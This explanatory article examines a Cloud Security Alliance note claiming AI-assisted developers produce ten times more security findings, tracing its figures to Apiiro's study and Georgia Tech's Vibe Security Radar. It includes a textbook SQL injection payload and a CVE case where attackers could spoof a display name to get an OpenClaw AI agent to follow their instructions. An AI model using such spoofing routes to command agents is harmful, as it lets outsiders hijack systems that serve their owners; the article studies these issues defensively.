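# The Cloud Security Alliance Report on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code

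## What the Cloud Security Alliance published

In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a not-for-profit industry body that issues guidance on cloud and AI security, published "Vibe Coding's Security Debt: The AI-Generated CVE Surge", a research note on security flaws in code that developers write with AI. Its main claim is that AI-assisted developers at Fortune 50 companies, the fifty largest American companies by revenue, commit code at three to four times the rate of their peers and introduce security findings at ten times the rate.

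In organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, AI writes roughly half of all committed code, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode sells tools that scan code for flaws. At that volume, a tenfold rise in security problems would be very serious. But "commit" and "security finding" are technical terms with narrower meanings than a newcomer would guess, and CSA did not measure the rise itself.

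### Who stands behind the note

CSA published the note through its AI Safety Initiative on CSA Labs, a site for early work. According to its page, the note was published on 4 April 2026 and last changed on 20 May 2026. The initiative's home page is now titled CSAI Foundation, which CSA describes as an independent foundation for AI security research and standards. The foundation has an advisory committee with members from the leading AI labs, cloud providers and government. Security companies pay for some of its work. In August 2026 it announced a new centre with the data-security firm Rubrik as lead benefactor, and it welcomed Qualys and Zscaler, which also sell security products, as members.

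The note has much less authority than all of that suggests. Its pages are labeled "Unofficial AI-assisted Research". Other notes in the same series carry a notice that they had no official CSA review, and there is little reason to think CSA handled this one differently. "AI-assisted" means that an AI system had some part in producing the note, but how large a part is unknown.

CSA produces its official research differently. Its *CSA Research* page describes working groups in more than 20 areas of cloud computing, in which specialists volunteer their time and try to reach a consensus. This gives several people who know the subject the chance to object to imprecise statements, though consensus among industry volunteers doesn't guarantee truth.

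The note may still be correct, since an unreviewed document can copy a figure accurately. But it is wrong to quote the headline figure as something "CSA found," and CSA's name on the page should not count as a second check on it.

### Where the figures come from

CSA collected no data for the note. The headline repeats a result published by Apiiro, a company that sells software for managing the security risks in a firm's code. Apiiro analysed code from large companies and compared developers who used AI assistants with those who did not. Anyone who quotes the note is therefore at least two steps away from the measurement.

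The note's other main figures also come from elsewhere. One is a Georgia Tech count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that researchers could trace to AI coding tools. Another comes from the first edition of Veracode's report, for which the company gave AI models programming tasks and checked the results for flaws. The note also discusses laboratory findings that AI models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Packages are ready-made bundles of code that programmers download and build on.

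| Claim in the note | Original source | Kind of evidence | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted developers commit three to four times as often and introduce findings at ten times the rate | Apiiro | A company's analysis of code at large firms | Commits and scanner alerts |
| 35 CVEs disclosed in March 2026 came from AI-written code | Georgia Tech | Public vulnerability records, traced back to the faulty code | CVEs |
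| 45% of AI-written code samples have a security flaw | Veracode | A company's laboratory test | Code samples from set tasks |
| AI models recommend packages that do not exist | Laboratory researchers | Tests of AI models | Package names |

In 2026, Veracode found flaws in roughly 44% of tasks, compared with the earlier figure of 45%. CSA's initiative also added recommendations for companies that use AI to write code.

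The last column of the table gives the unit for each row. Because the units differ, the numbers can't be added together, and a high number in one row does not confirm a high number in another. Readers are most likely to confuse the finding with the CVE, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to follow a single flaw.

### From a commit to a finding

Take an invented case. A furniture company sells online, and its staff want to look up orders by the customer's name. A developer asks an AI assistant for a search page. The assistant writes a function that takes whatever the employee types and pastes it into a database command, between the quotation marks:

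`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '...'`

If the employee types "Jones", the database returns Jones's orders. But somebody could type `x' OR '1'='1`. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The command now returns every order where the customer is x or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every order the company has taken.

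Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the command, and it is one of the oldest flaws on the web. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw, lists it as CWE-89. That label applies to the furniture company's search page and to every other program with the same flaw.

Suppose the developer tries the page with a few names, sees that it works and never reads the function. This is vibe coding, which means building software by instructing an AI and accepting its code with little or no reading. Another developer might use the same assistant but read the function line by line and spot the mistake. The note's title refers to "vibe coding", but the headline is about AI-assisted developers in general, so it covers both developers.

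The developer now saves the work as a commit, a set of changes recorded in the repository, which is the shared store of a project's code. Commits have no standard size. One person might save the whole search page in a single commit and a colleague might save the same page in six, so a developer who commits four times as often has not necessarily written four times as much code. When the page is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project. Other people usually look at the code at this point.

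Scanners often run at this point too. Many use static analysis, which means they check code for flaws without running it. To catch an injection flaw, a scanner of this kind typically looks for a path that carries text from outside the program, through one function after another, into a database command without making it safe. In the furniture company's code, the scanner detects such a path and raises an alert, called a security finding, that gives the file, the line, the label CWE-89 and a severity rating.

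Now suppose that the scanning software raises three more alerts on the same pull request:

- The developer has left a database password in a settings file.
- The page depends on an old version of a free date-formatting package, and that version has a publicly known flaw.
- A test script also pastes text into a database command, but the script only ever runs on made-up data.

The company's dashboard shows four findings. Two are real mistakes in the new code, one is a flaw that someone outside the company wrote years ago, and one is harmless. If the company ran a second scanner, both tools would probably report the injection flaw, and the total would be five until somebody removed the duplicate.

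The headline's wording is a little off, because the flaws developers introduce are different from the findings scanners produce. The number of findings depends on the code, but also on which tools a company runs and how it has set them up. Apiiro's figure is still useful, because if the same scanner raises far more alerts for one group of developers than for another, something about their work probably does differ. But it isn't safe to assume that ten times the findings means ten times the exploitable holes.

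After a colleague confirms that the injection flaw is real, the developer makes a short repair, changing the function to send the command and the customer's name to the database separately. The database then treats whatever the employee types as a name and never as part of the command. The developer saves the change as a new commit, the scanner runs again, and the alert closes.

This can take much longer in a large company than in the example. The CSAI Foundation describes the older routine as scheduled assessments, queues sorted by severity score and monthly patch windows. A finding with a mid-range score can wait in such a queue for a long time. Security debt, the other term in the note's title, is the known flaws that a company leaves unfixed. By one common measure, a flaw becomes debt once it has been open for more than a year.

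### Why most flaws never receive a CVE

The furniture company's flaw is now gone, and it never received a CVE identifier. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public list that dates from 1999. Each entry covers one disclosed vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and has an identifier made up of a year and a number.

The list exists for coordination. When thousands of organisations run the same product, they, its maker and the companies that build scanners need a shared name for each flaw. Otherwise it is hard to be sure that everyone means the same problem and is replacing the right versions. The furniture company's search page runs in only one place, so the company can repair it alone and nobody outside has anything to install. Even if the flaw had reached the live site and a thief had used it to copy the orders, the public might have heard about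 a data breach, but there would probably have been no CVE.

There are exceptions, such as the CVEs that some cloud providers now publish for flaws in services only they operate. But flaws in code that a bank or a retailer writes for its own use mostly stay off the CVE list, and large companies write a lot of such code.

If the same faulty function is in a free order-management package that 3,000 shops have installed, it could get a CVE, but several things have to happen first. Somebody has to notice the flaw and report it rather than ignore it, sell it or use it. The report has to reach one of the several hundred organisations that can assign CVE identifiers, many of which are software makers. That organisation has to agree that the flaw is a vulnerability, assign an identifier and publish a record with a description, the affected versions and usually a CWE number. The process can stop at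 any of these points. For example, the package's maintainers might fix the function in their next release and tell nobody, in which case the flaw will never appear on the CVE list.

Once the record is public, scanners at the 3,000 shops can compare the installed version of the package with the list, and each can raise an alert, as happened with the old date-formatting package in the furniture company's code. One mistake in a shared package can therefore lead to one CVE and 3,000 findings, while the same mistake in a private search page led to one finding and no CVE. There is no fixed ratio between the two counts, and either can rise sharply while the other stays flat.

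The surge in CVEs in the note's title is based on Georgia Tech's count, which includes 35 cases from March 2026. The ten-times figure in the headline refers to findings at very large companies, and most of those findings could never become CVEs, however serious they were. Neither Apiiro nor Georgia Tech measured whether developers with AI assistants cause ten times as many CVEs as their colleagues, though someone reading the note quickly could combine the title and the headline and conclude that they do.

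## The Apiiro study behind the ten-times figure

The headline in CSA's note comes from *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities*, a blog post by Itay Nussbaum, a product manager at Apiiro. The company published it on 4 September 2025, seven months before the note. The post is short, with one paragraph on method and five groups of results, and ends with an invitation to a demonstration of Apiiro's product.

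Apiiro ran its own software, Deep Code Analysis, over tens of thousands of repositories. Several thousand developers "across Fortune 50 enterprises" had worked on this code, with a variety of AI assistants. Apiiro compared developers with and without an assistant, and also compared the new findings of June 2025 with those of December 2024.

Apiiro does not explain how it decided who counted as AI-assisted. The group could include both someone who accepts a suggestion once a week and someone who lets the assistant write everything. Apiiro also writes of "AI-generated code", but if it worked from a list of people with licences, it could not have known which lines the assistant had written.

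These are all the results, with each percentage also turned into a multiple:

| What Apiiro counted | Published result | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 3 to 4 times those of developers without AI | 3 to 4 |
| Pull requests | Down by nearly a third | About 0.7 |
| Security findings | 10 times more for AI-assisted teams | 10 |
| New findings per month | Over 10,000 by June 2025, a tenfold rise since December 2024 | 10 |
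| Trivial syntax errors | Down 76% | 0.24 |
| Logic bugs | Down more than 60% | Under 0.4 |
| Privilege escalation paths | Up 322% | 4.2 |
| Architectural design flaws | Up 153% | 2.5 |
| Exposed Azure keys | Nearly twice as often | Just under 2 |

Syntax errors break the grammar of the programming language and usually stop the program from running, so developers find most of them within minutes. Code with a logic bug runs but does the wrong thing. A privilege escalation path lets somebody with few rights gain more, such as a customer who can become an administrator. An architectural design flaw is a mistake in a system's plan, such as a service that trusts every request from inside the company network without checking who sent it. The Azure keys are credentials that programs use to log in to Microsoft's cloud, and anybody who can read them in the code can use them too.

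Apiiro gives no raw counts for the percentages. A rise of 322% could take a company from 9 privilege escalation paths to 38, or from 9,000 to 38,000.

### One company or several?

SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025), a news story from the same day, reports that the study covers a single Fortune 20 company. The company had more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 repositories, and it used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests and writes code inside a developer's editor.

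The two descriptions probably refer to the same data, from one company. A Fortune 20 company is also a Fortune 50 company, 7,000 is "several thousand", and 62,000 is "tens of thousands". Apiiro also mentions in its post that Citi has 40,000 developers. Several thousand would be a small share of the developers at even one company that size, and an oddly small sample from several. Some doubt remains because the "variety of coding assistants" doesn't fit a study of Copilot users.

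Apiiro most likely had a result about one of its customers, although CSA's phrase "developers at Fortune 50 companies" sounds like a result about large companies in general. At one company, a single decision can change all the numbers. Managers might have given Copilot to the cloud team first, or connected a few thousand neglected repositories to the scanner in March. In a sample of twenty companies, the effects of such decisions would partly cancel out.

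The accounts also seem to disagree about the trend. SiliconANGLE describes findings "peaking in mid-2025", while Apiiro says the curve is still accelerating. Both descriptions fit if the data stop in June 2025 and June was the highest month. In that case, the data don't show what happened from July onward, yet CSA was repeating the figure in April 2026 as though it described the present.

### Two meanings of "ten times"

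Apiiro uses the tenfold figure for two different comparisons in its post. It first writes that AI-assisted teams "shipped 10× more security findings", which compares two groups of people. It then reports "a 10× spike in just six months" in new findings in AI-generated code, which is growth over time within one group.

Findings in AI-assisted code can grow tenfold without anyone's code getting worse, if more developers start using an assistant. In a hypothetical company with 7,000 developers, 500 use an AI assistant in December 2024, and the scanner raises two findings a month for each of them, or 1,000 in total. By June 2025, 5,000 developers use the assistant, and the scanner still raises two findings a month for each, or 10,000 in total. If it also raises two a month for each developer without an assistant, the two groups have the same number of findings per developer.

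The reverse can also happen. If 500 developers use the assistant throughout the year and each has twenty findings a month, while everybody else has two, assistant users have ten times as many findings per person even though monthly findings don't increase over the year.

Readers of the post have differed over whether Apiiro meant the gap or the growth. The takeaway at the top of CSA's note gives the gap, while the body of the same note and another CSA note in the series, from 31 March 2026, give the growth. In the trade press, IT Brew's *AI is fixing coding typos, but creating ‘timebombs’* reports a tenfold uptick since December 2024, and SiliconANGLE reports a tenfold increase among Copilot users. TechRadar's *AI is creating code faster* also compares June with December, but it presents the result about commits as showing that AI is "4x quicker than humans", which Apiiro did not measure.

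The growth claim has better support because Apiiro gives two dates and a count for it. For the gap, Apiiro gives neither the number of people in each group nor the number of findings. It also refers to "teams" here, so the ten could be a ratio of total findings, unadjusted for the number of developers in each group. CSA's headline changed "teams" to "developers". Two separate measurements could both be ten by coincidence, but it is quite possible that Apiiro measured one tenfold change and described it in two ways.

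Apiiro had used the number before, but not always for the same quantity, so it helps to check what each "10x" refers to. In February 2025, *Faster code, greater risks* (Nussbaum, 2025) reported a "10X surge" over a year in repositories containing unprotected APIs. An API lets one program request data or actions from another, and these APIs didn't check who was making the request or what it contained. The post's summary applies the tenfold increase to the APIs themselves, but its body applies it to the repositories containing them. In August, Apiiro's chief executive, Idan Plotnik, gave an interview at the Black Hat security conference that the company sponsored. SC Media advertised the interview with "10x more vulnerabilities" and credited research from Fortune 500 companies.

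### Working the arithmetic

The monthly total for AI-assisted code is a product of three quantities:

monthly findings = AI-assisted developers × commits per developer × findings per commit

For the total to grow tenfold, the growth factors of these three quantities must multiply to ten. Apiiro's post opens with chief executives ordering their staff to use AI, so the number of AI-assisted developers may well have risen a lot in those six months. The table shows how much growth would still have to come from the other two quantities. Its last column also assumes that each developer made 50% more commits in June than in December, which is a guess for illustration.

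| Growth in AI-assisted developers | Growth in findings per developer | Growth in findings per commit, if commits per developer rose by half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 times | 5 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 5 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | None | A fall of a third |

If the number of users tripled, which would not be unusual in the middle of a company's rollout, the tenfold growth would be about 3.3 times per developer.

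If AI-assisted developers instead really had ten times as many findings each, then each commit had between 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 and 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 times as many, because these developers made three to four times as many commits. This is still a large difference, but it doesn't account for commit size. If the AI-assisted commits were on average twice as long, findings per line were only 1.25 to 1.7 times higher. If they were three times as long, there was hardly any difference per line. But some people who work with an assistant commit in many small steps, and if the AI-assisted commits were half as long, findings per line were five to nearly seven times higher.

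A security team has to deal with every finding, however much code came with it, so its workload depends on the total. Judging whether AI writes worse code than people do requires the rate of findings per line, which Apiiro did not publish.

The absolute numbers are less alarming than the multiples. If SiliconANGLE's description is right, 10,000 new findings a month across 62,000 repositories is about one for every six repositories, or 1.4 for each of the 7,000 developers. If only a quarter of the developers used Copilot, it is closer to six per Copilot user. The December total would have been around 1,000, which is very low for a company of this size. The simplest explanation is that few of its developers had Copilot yet.

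It would not take much to settle all this. Apiiro would have to publish:

- the number of developers in each group in June 2025, and the findings for each group, which would show whether there is a tenfold gap
- the number of AI-assisted developers in December 2024, which would show how much of the growth came from new users
- the lines of code that each group changed, which would show whether the code itself was worse
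- the findings by type, with a note of any change to the scanner in those six months.

Apiiro must already hold most of these, since it couldn't have calculated its ratios otherwise.

### Why Apiiro blames the assistants

Apiiro's explanation centres on the size of pull requests. AI-assisted developers committed more often but opened fewer pull requests, and each one touched more files and services. If the commit and pull request figures compare the same two groups, an average AI-assisted pull request contained roughly four and a half to six times as many commits as an ordinary one. A colleague has to read all of this before approving it. Nussbaum told IT Brew that with a very large pull request "it's really hard to do a proper review".

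In one example from Apiiro, a single AI-driven pull request changed an authorization header in several services. An authorization header is the part of a message in which one program proves to another that it has permission to make a request. One downstream service did not get the update, and its authorization check failed without any visible error, which could have exposed internal parts of the system to outsiders. No single file contained an obvious mistake. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to know that the other service existed and depended on the old header.

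The example fits the rest of Apiiro's results. An assistant that works from the files it is given should be good at syntax and the logic of one function, but worse at things that depend on knowledge of the whole company's systems. Apiiro reports this pattern, with fewer small errors and more design flaws. It also had access to real code from a large company, which most researchers never see.

However, large pull requests do not explain a tenfold rise in findings very well. If a developer submits the same code as one large pull request instead of six small ones, a scanner that checks it on submission will raise the same number of alerts. Bundling can change the count only if Apiiro scans after review, when reviewers of small pull requests have already removed some flaws, or if the developer makes more tangled changes when working on many files at once. Apiiro doesn't say when it counted the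 findings. Its argument is a much better reason to expect more flaws to get past review, but it offers no data on that. It writes that the results mean "more emergency hotfixes, more incident response" without reporting the number of hotfixes or incidents.

The fall in pull requests may also be peculiar to this company. In his February 2025 post, Nussbaum used data from dozens of enterprises and found that pull requests had risen by 70% since the third quarter of 2022, while the number of developers had risen by 20%. He attributed the rise in pull requests to AI. GitKraken, which sells tools for developers, reports in *The AI Multiplier Effect* that regular users of AI open 3.7 times as many pull requests a week as developers who don't use it. Its data came from different companies than Apiiro's, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But if pull requests can increase with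 AI use at some companies and decrease at others, then an assistant does not by itself make them fewer and larger, and a company could ask for smaller ones.

### What the extra findings were

Apart from the two totals, no row in the results table shows an increase close to tenfold. Privilege escalation paths rose to 4.2 times their comparison level, design flaws to 2.5 times and exposed Azure keys to almost twice. Syntax errors and logic bugs fell. A total cannot rise tenfold if every part of it rises by less than that. So unless Apiiro calculated the percentages on a different basis from the total, some other kind of finding must have risen more than tenfold, and the post has no separate figure for it.

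The surge probably came from two factors that SiliconANGLE names, open-source dependencies and "secure coding issues". Open-source dependencies are free packages like the furniture company's date-formatting one, so the flaw behind such an alert is usually in code someone else wrote.

A single new line in a settings file can produce a dozen dependency alerts, because one package often needs several others, each of which may need more. Alerts can also appear when nobody has changed the code, since a new CVE for an old package may trigger one in every repository that contains it. It is unclear whether Apiiro counted such alerts as new findings.

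Dependency alerts still matter, because attackers can exploit a vulnerable package the company runs, whoever wrote it. Either the developer or the assistant chose to add the package, and an assistant trained on old code may well suggest an old version. But the usual fix is to install a newer version, and a rise in these alerts is weak evidence that AI writes flawed code.

Apiiro reports increases of 322% in privilege escalation paths and 153% in design flaws, which it calls "timebombs", but doesn't say whether these are raw counts or rates. If they are raw counts, they have to be set against three to four times as many commits. Privilege escalation paths per commit would then be 1.1 to 1.4 times as common as before, and design flaws per commit would be less common, at 0.6 to 0.8 times the earlier rate. If the percentages are already rates per commit or per line, the increases are serious.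 Apiiro's contrast between harmless typos and dangerous architecture depends on which reading is correct.

Some of the findings may also be false positives. Apiiro writes that scanners miss design flaws of this kind, yet it counted them with its own analysis software and does not report that anyone checked a sample by hand. A month before the study, Tal and Bor wrote on Apiiro's blog, in *A Completely New Way to Fix Design and Code Risks* (2025), that one in ten vulnerabilities in AI-generated code is "actively exploitable". At that rate, 10,000 findings a month would include at most 1,000 exploitable flaws, and fewer if some of the findings are not vulnerabilities. That would still be a serious problem for any company. According to TechIntelPro's *Apiiro Launches AI-SAST to Detect, Validate & Fix Code Vulnerabilities* (2025), Apiiro released a new scanner in December 2025 designed to eliminate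 false positives, so it presumably regarded them as a real problem with existing scanners.

False alarms and changes in scanning affect the two meanings of "ten times" differently. If the company switched on new scanning rules in March, findings would jump between December and June even if the code stayed the same, and the growth figure would be too high. The gap between the two groups would be affected much less, because the same scanner checks both at any one time. A different weakness of the gap is that the two groups may never have been alike.

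### Who chooses to use an assistant

Suppose a company offers Copilot to anyone who asks for it. The people who ask are likely to be those who already write a lot of code. If they commit four times as often as their colleagues a year later, the company can't credit Copilot with the whole difference, because they may have committed three times as often before they had it. The part of the difference that comes from who chose to use the tool is called a selection effect.

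GitClear, a company that measures developers' output, could test for this because it followed the same people over time. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, by GitClear's chief executive (Harding, 2026), covers 2,172 developer-weeks of work, with data from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. That is a small sample, about as much work as 42 people do in a year. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported that regular AI users had about four times the output of non-users. But the regular users' output had risen only about 12% from a year earlier. Non-users' output fell by around 2%, which was not statistically significant.

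The regular users' output is now four times that of the other group. Over the past year it rose 12% while the other group's fell 2%, so a year earlier it was about 3.5 times as high (4 × 0.98 ÷ 1.12). This estimate is rough, because the yearly changes are medians and the fourfold gap may not be. Still, most of the gap existed before these developers moved to heavier use of AI. The fourfold gap is also close to Apiiro's finding of three to four times as many commits. If most of the gap at Apiiro's customer also existed beforehand, Copilot itself caused only a small part of it.

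But LeadDev also reported that the heaviest users' output rose by 81% in the year, and it would be hard to attribute all of that increase to selection.

GitKraken, which worked with GitClear on the research, lists some ways heavy AI users differ from other developers. More of them are senior engineers, who have access to more of the codebase. They more often work at startups, where developers produced 89% more than at large enterprises. They also use AI most in their busiest weeks, so comparing weeks with and without AI partly means comparing busy weeks with quiet ones. The difference between startups and enterprises can't matter within a single company, but the other two can.

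Seniority could affect the kind of findings as well as the number. Senior engineers make fewer trivial mistakes. They also set up logins, permissions and cloud accounts, so their mistakes are more likely to be privilege escalation paths or leaked cloud keys. Apiiro attributes this same pattern to AI. SiliconANGLE adds that Copilot users exposed more cloud credentials, while the other developers were more likely to expose generic API tokens, which are passwords for various online services. AI might cause this difference, but two groups with different jobs would also leak different secrets.

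Apiiro could have dealt with much of this by comparing each developer's findings before and after they got Copilot. It published no such comparison.

### What Apiiro had to sell

Apiiro launched AutoFix, an AI agent that repairs security flaws, on 4 August 2025, and published the study exactly one month later. In the post, Apiiro concludes that a company which adopts an AI coding assistant should adopt an AI security agent at the same time, then describes its own. TechIntelPro's *Apiiro Hits 104% ARR Growth as Fortune 500 Adopt Agentic AppSec* (2026) reports that Apiiro's annual recurring revenue grew 104% in 2025, as large companies struggled with AI-generated code.

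This interest doesn't make the figure false. Apiiro could only do the study because big companies pay it to analyse their code. But it chose which results to publish, and it left out the ones an outsider would need to check the figure.

### A second company, with more of the numbers

Apiiro gave more detail in a later study, *More Code = Wider Attack Surface* (Nussbaum, 2026), which examined one Fortune 500 company from June 2023 to November 2025. The company had 26,500 repositories and 14,000 developers, some of whom used Copilot. Nussbaum begins by repeating the claim of ten times more findings from "AI-assisted teams", but this time he counted open-source packages and API entry points instead of findings. He argues that each one gives attackers another thing to try.

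He says packages multiply because assistants don't know which ones a company already uses. For example, three developers ask for code that fetches a web page, and the assistant suggests a package called axios to the first, node-fetch to the second, and got to the third. All three packages do the same job, but the company now has to keep each one up to date.

The study compares repositories where somebody used Copilot to those where nobody did. In the table below, the first three rows and the last row are Nussbaum's figures, and the others come from dividing his averages.

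| Average per repository | With Copilot | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 349 | 195 | 1.8 |
| Developers | 6.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Open-source packages | 832 | 397 | 2.1 |
| Commits per developer, by division | 53 | 72 | 0.7 |
| Packages per developer, by division | 126 | 147 | 0.9 |
| Packages per commit, by division | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Packages per commit, as published | 4.16 | 2.91 | 1.4 |

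The Copilot repositories had more commits and packages, but far more people worked on them, so they had fewer of both per developer. This comparison is rough because it divides one average by another, counts a person who works in six repositories six times, and includes people in Copilot repositories who didn't use Copilot. It doesn't establish that Copilot slows people down, but it also shows no sign of developers committing three to four times as often. Nussbaum also reports 18% more commits per session with Copilot, and gains for 44% of developers after they began to use it, with the best improving up to sevenfold.

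The published figures for packages per commit are higher than the average number of packages divided by the average number of commits. Nussbaum probably calculated the ratio for each repository and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to repositories with few commits. A repository with ten packages and one commit has a ratio of 10, and one with a hundred packages and a hundred commits has a ratio of 1. The average ratio is 5.5, although the two together have only about 1.1 packages per commit. Neither method is wrong, but Copilot repositories have 43% more packages per commit by one and 17% more by the other.

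The weakest part of the study is its attribution of the growth in the whole company's code to Copilot. Nussbaum reports that API records grew from 54,627 to 79,630. In one place he says this happened between June and October 2025, but in his summary nearly the same growth took the full two and a half years. Meanwhile, the number of paid Copilot licences rose from 183 to 267, enough for less than 2% of the company's 14,000 developers. If those 267 people had caused all the growth, each would have added about 94 API records and more than 5,000 package records. Either the other 98% were responsible for most of the growth, or many of them used assistants that Nussbaum did not count, in which case the repositories "without Copilot" were not free of AI.

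## Georgia Tech's count of CVEs traced to AI tools

The "surge" in CSA's title comes from the work of Georgia Tech researchers, who start with public vulnerabilities and look for the ones that came from an AI tool. Apiiro instead counted alerts in private code, mostly without showing which lines an assistant had written.

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) publishes its count on a website called *Vibe Security Radar*. The latest count covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026. In that time, the Radar checked 46,831 advisories, the public notices that describe a vulnerability and the versions it affects, and linked 78 to AI tools.

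Hanqing Zhao, a graduate research assistant, founded the project. "Everyone is saying AI code is insecure, but nobody is actually tracking it," he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. SSLab has put its software online so others can repeat the work, though a full run copies about 10,000 repositories and needs two terabytes of disk space.

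One of the 78 cases is CVE-2026-32021, a medium-severity flaw in OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Its owner can list the people whose instructions it should follow. On Feishu, a workplace chat service, OpenClaw accepted a message if either the sender's fixed ID or their display name matched an entry on this list. An attacker could therefore get in by changing their display name to an ID on the list. The dashboard gives only the verdict on each case, so the following account of the commits behind this one is a reconstruction from the method.

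### Finding the fix

The Radar first downloads advisories from several public databases, including GitHub's and the US government's. The one for CVE-2026-32021 describes the problem with display names and lists the affected versions as those before 2026.2.22. Some advisories have a GitHub identifier but no CVE number, and the Radar counts those too. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* gives an early example, an input-handling bug in a toolkit called x402. The "35 CVEs" in CSA's note may therefore include a few flaws without CVE numbers.

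Next, the Radar looks for the commit that fixed the flaw. Many advisories link to it. For the rest, the Radar searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number, and a language model helps search the project's history. The search can pick the wrong commit, such as one that only adds the CVE's number to a list of changes.

By 24 March the Radar had found a fix for only 24% of its advisories, or about 11,240. The method can't handle closed-source products, because nobody outside the company can see the code. Some open-source maintainers also put unlabelled fixes in large updates, where they are hard to find.

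The Radar's analysis of the other 35,600 or so advisories stops before it checks for AI. They should not be treated as human-written, and Zhao does not treat them that way. "It means we could not detect AI involvement in those cases," he told The Register.

### Tracing it back

Most projects track their history with a program called Git, whose "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. The Radar runs blame on the lines that the fix removed or altered to find where they came from. In OpenClaw, the fix presumably changed the line that compared display names, so blame would identify the last commit to change that line before the fix.

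Researchers call this approach SZZ, after the three people who described it in 2005. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) tested it on the Linux kernel, whose developers often record which earlier commit caused the bug they are fixing. On average, 49% of the commits SZZ picked were correct, and it found 60% of the commits that had caused the bugs. A version designed for security flaws did slightly worse.

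Git blame finds the last change to a line, which may not be the change that made it unsafe. If a person wrote a faulty line in 2021 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, renamed a variable in it in 2025, git blame would lead to Claude Code. This could happen quite often. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), a census of 180 million repositories, reports that Claude Code does a lot of maintenance work.

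SZZ also fails when a fix only adds lines. If a page never checked whether visitors had logged in, the fix adds a check and may delete nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace. Zhao regards missing checks as a typical fault of AI agents. "When an agent builds something without authentication, that's not a typo," he says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, calling it a design flaw. The Radar may well be weakest on the flaws that worry him most, though it does catch some of them, including another OpenClaw case in which the program failed to check where a file link led.

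Sometimes no single commit introduces a vulnerability. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) describes vulnerable code that one pull request adds but leaves switched off, and that a later pull request switches on. If a person wrote the code and an AI agent switched it on, it is unclear which of them caused the vulnerability.

AI agents are much better at tracing than SZZ. Risse and Böhme had one read the fix, pick out a few telling phrases and search the project's history for them. On the Linux data, it scored 0.81 out of 1 and SZZ scored 0.54, on a measure that counts both wrong picks and missed commits. The Radar uses an agent only to check cases that blame has already produced. An agent's answer still isn't certain. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used an agent for tracing and treats its answer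 only as a "candidate".

### Looking for a signature

Once the Radar has a commit, it looks for marks left by AI tools. Claude Code adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author. Other tools commit from their own email address or leave a set phrase in the message. The Vibe Security Radar site lists 40 tools that the Radar can detect this way. The Radar ignores older bots such as Dependabot, which only updates packages.

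Searching for several kinds of mark finds more commits made with AI tools. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 Claude Code commits in a snapshot from October 2025, and a search for Anthropic's bot address alone would have found only 3.3% of them.

*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that a signature is evidence that the tool took part in the commit, but not that it wrote the faulty line. A developer could write OpenClaw's name check by hand, ask Claude Code for some tests, and save both in one commit with Claude's name on it. Names can also mislead, because Git lets people enter any name and quite a few programmers are called Devin, which is also the name of an AI coding agent.

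Missing signatures are probably a much bigger problem. When a developer accepts a suggestion from GitHub Copilot while typing, nothing in the commit records it. In data from December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot's settings files in 92,276 projects but its signature in fewer than 0.5% of commits. They found settings files for Cursor, another popular assistant, in 28,909 projects but no commits with its signature. Developers can also delete a signature before they publish.

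### Asking a language model

With only these steps, the Radar would produce many false cases. If blame led to the wrong commit for half of the 11,240 advisories with a fix, and 1% of those wrong commits happened to have an AI signature, there would be about 56 false cases, compared with a published total of 78. The count therefore depends heavily on the last step, in which a language model decides whether the signed commit caused the flaw.

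The model first reads the fix and describes the flaw. For CVE-2026-32021, it might write that the program trusts a name the sender can change. It then reads the signed commit and judges whether that commit introduced the flaw. If it finds no likely connection between the flaw and any signed commit, the Radar drops the case.

SSLab has changed this step over time. Its website describes a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, that does both parts. The software's documentation describes a quick screening followed by an AI agent that can take up to 50 actions in the project's repository, such as reading files and searching old commits. According to the developers' working notes for the *Vibe Security Radar*, a single investigating model has replaced a vote among three models. The dashboard names GPT-5.4 as the verifier for all ten cases it lists as recent, including CVE-2026-32021.

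SSLab says its quick screening is about 80% precise, so roughly one in five cases that pass it are wrong. If the agent caught none of these, about 16 of the 78 would be false. The agent presumably catches most of them, and the team also audits individual cases, but SSLab gives no error rate for the finished list.

The agent checks whether AI-written code helped cause the vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine made a stronger claim, that the flaws were "the direct result of AI-generated code". Because the agent receives only cases with a signature, it can remove false cases but can't add ones that the earlier steps missed.

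### What the count shows

| Period | Cases linked to AI tools |
|---|---|
| May to December 2025 | About 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
| March 2026, up to the 20th | 35 |
| Total on 20 March | 74 |
| Total on 24 March | 78 |

The figure of 35 for March covers only part of the month. The Register reported a total of 74 on 20 March, which equals the 35 plus the cases from 2025, January and February. At the same pace, March would have ended with about 54. The growth was therefore faster than CSA's note suggests, at least in the raw count.

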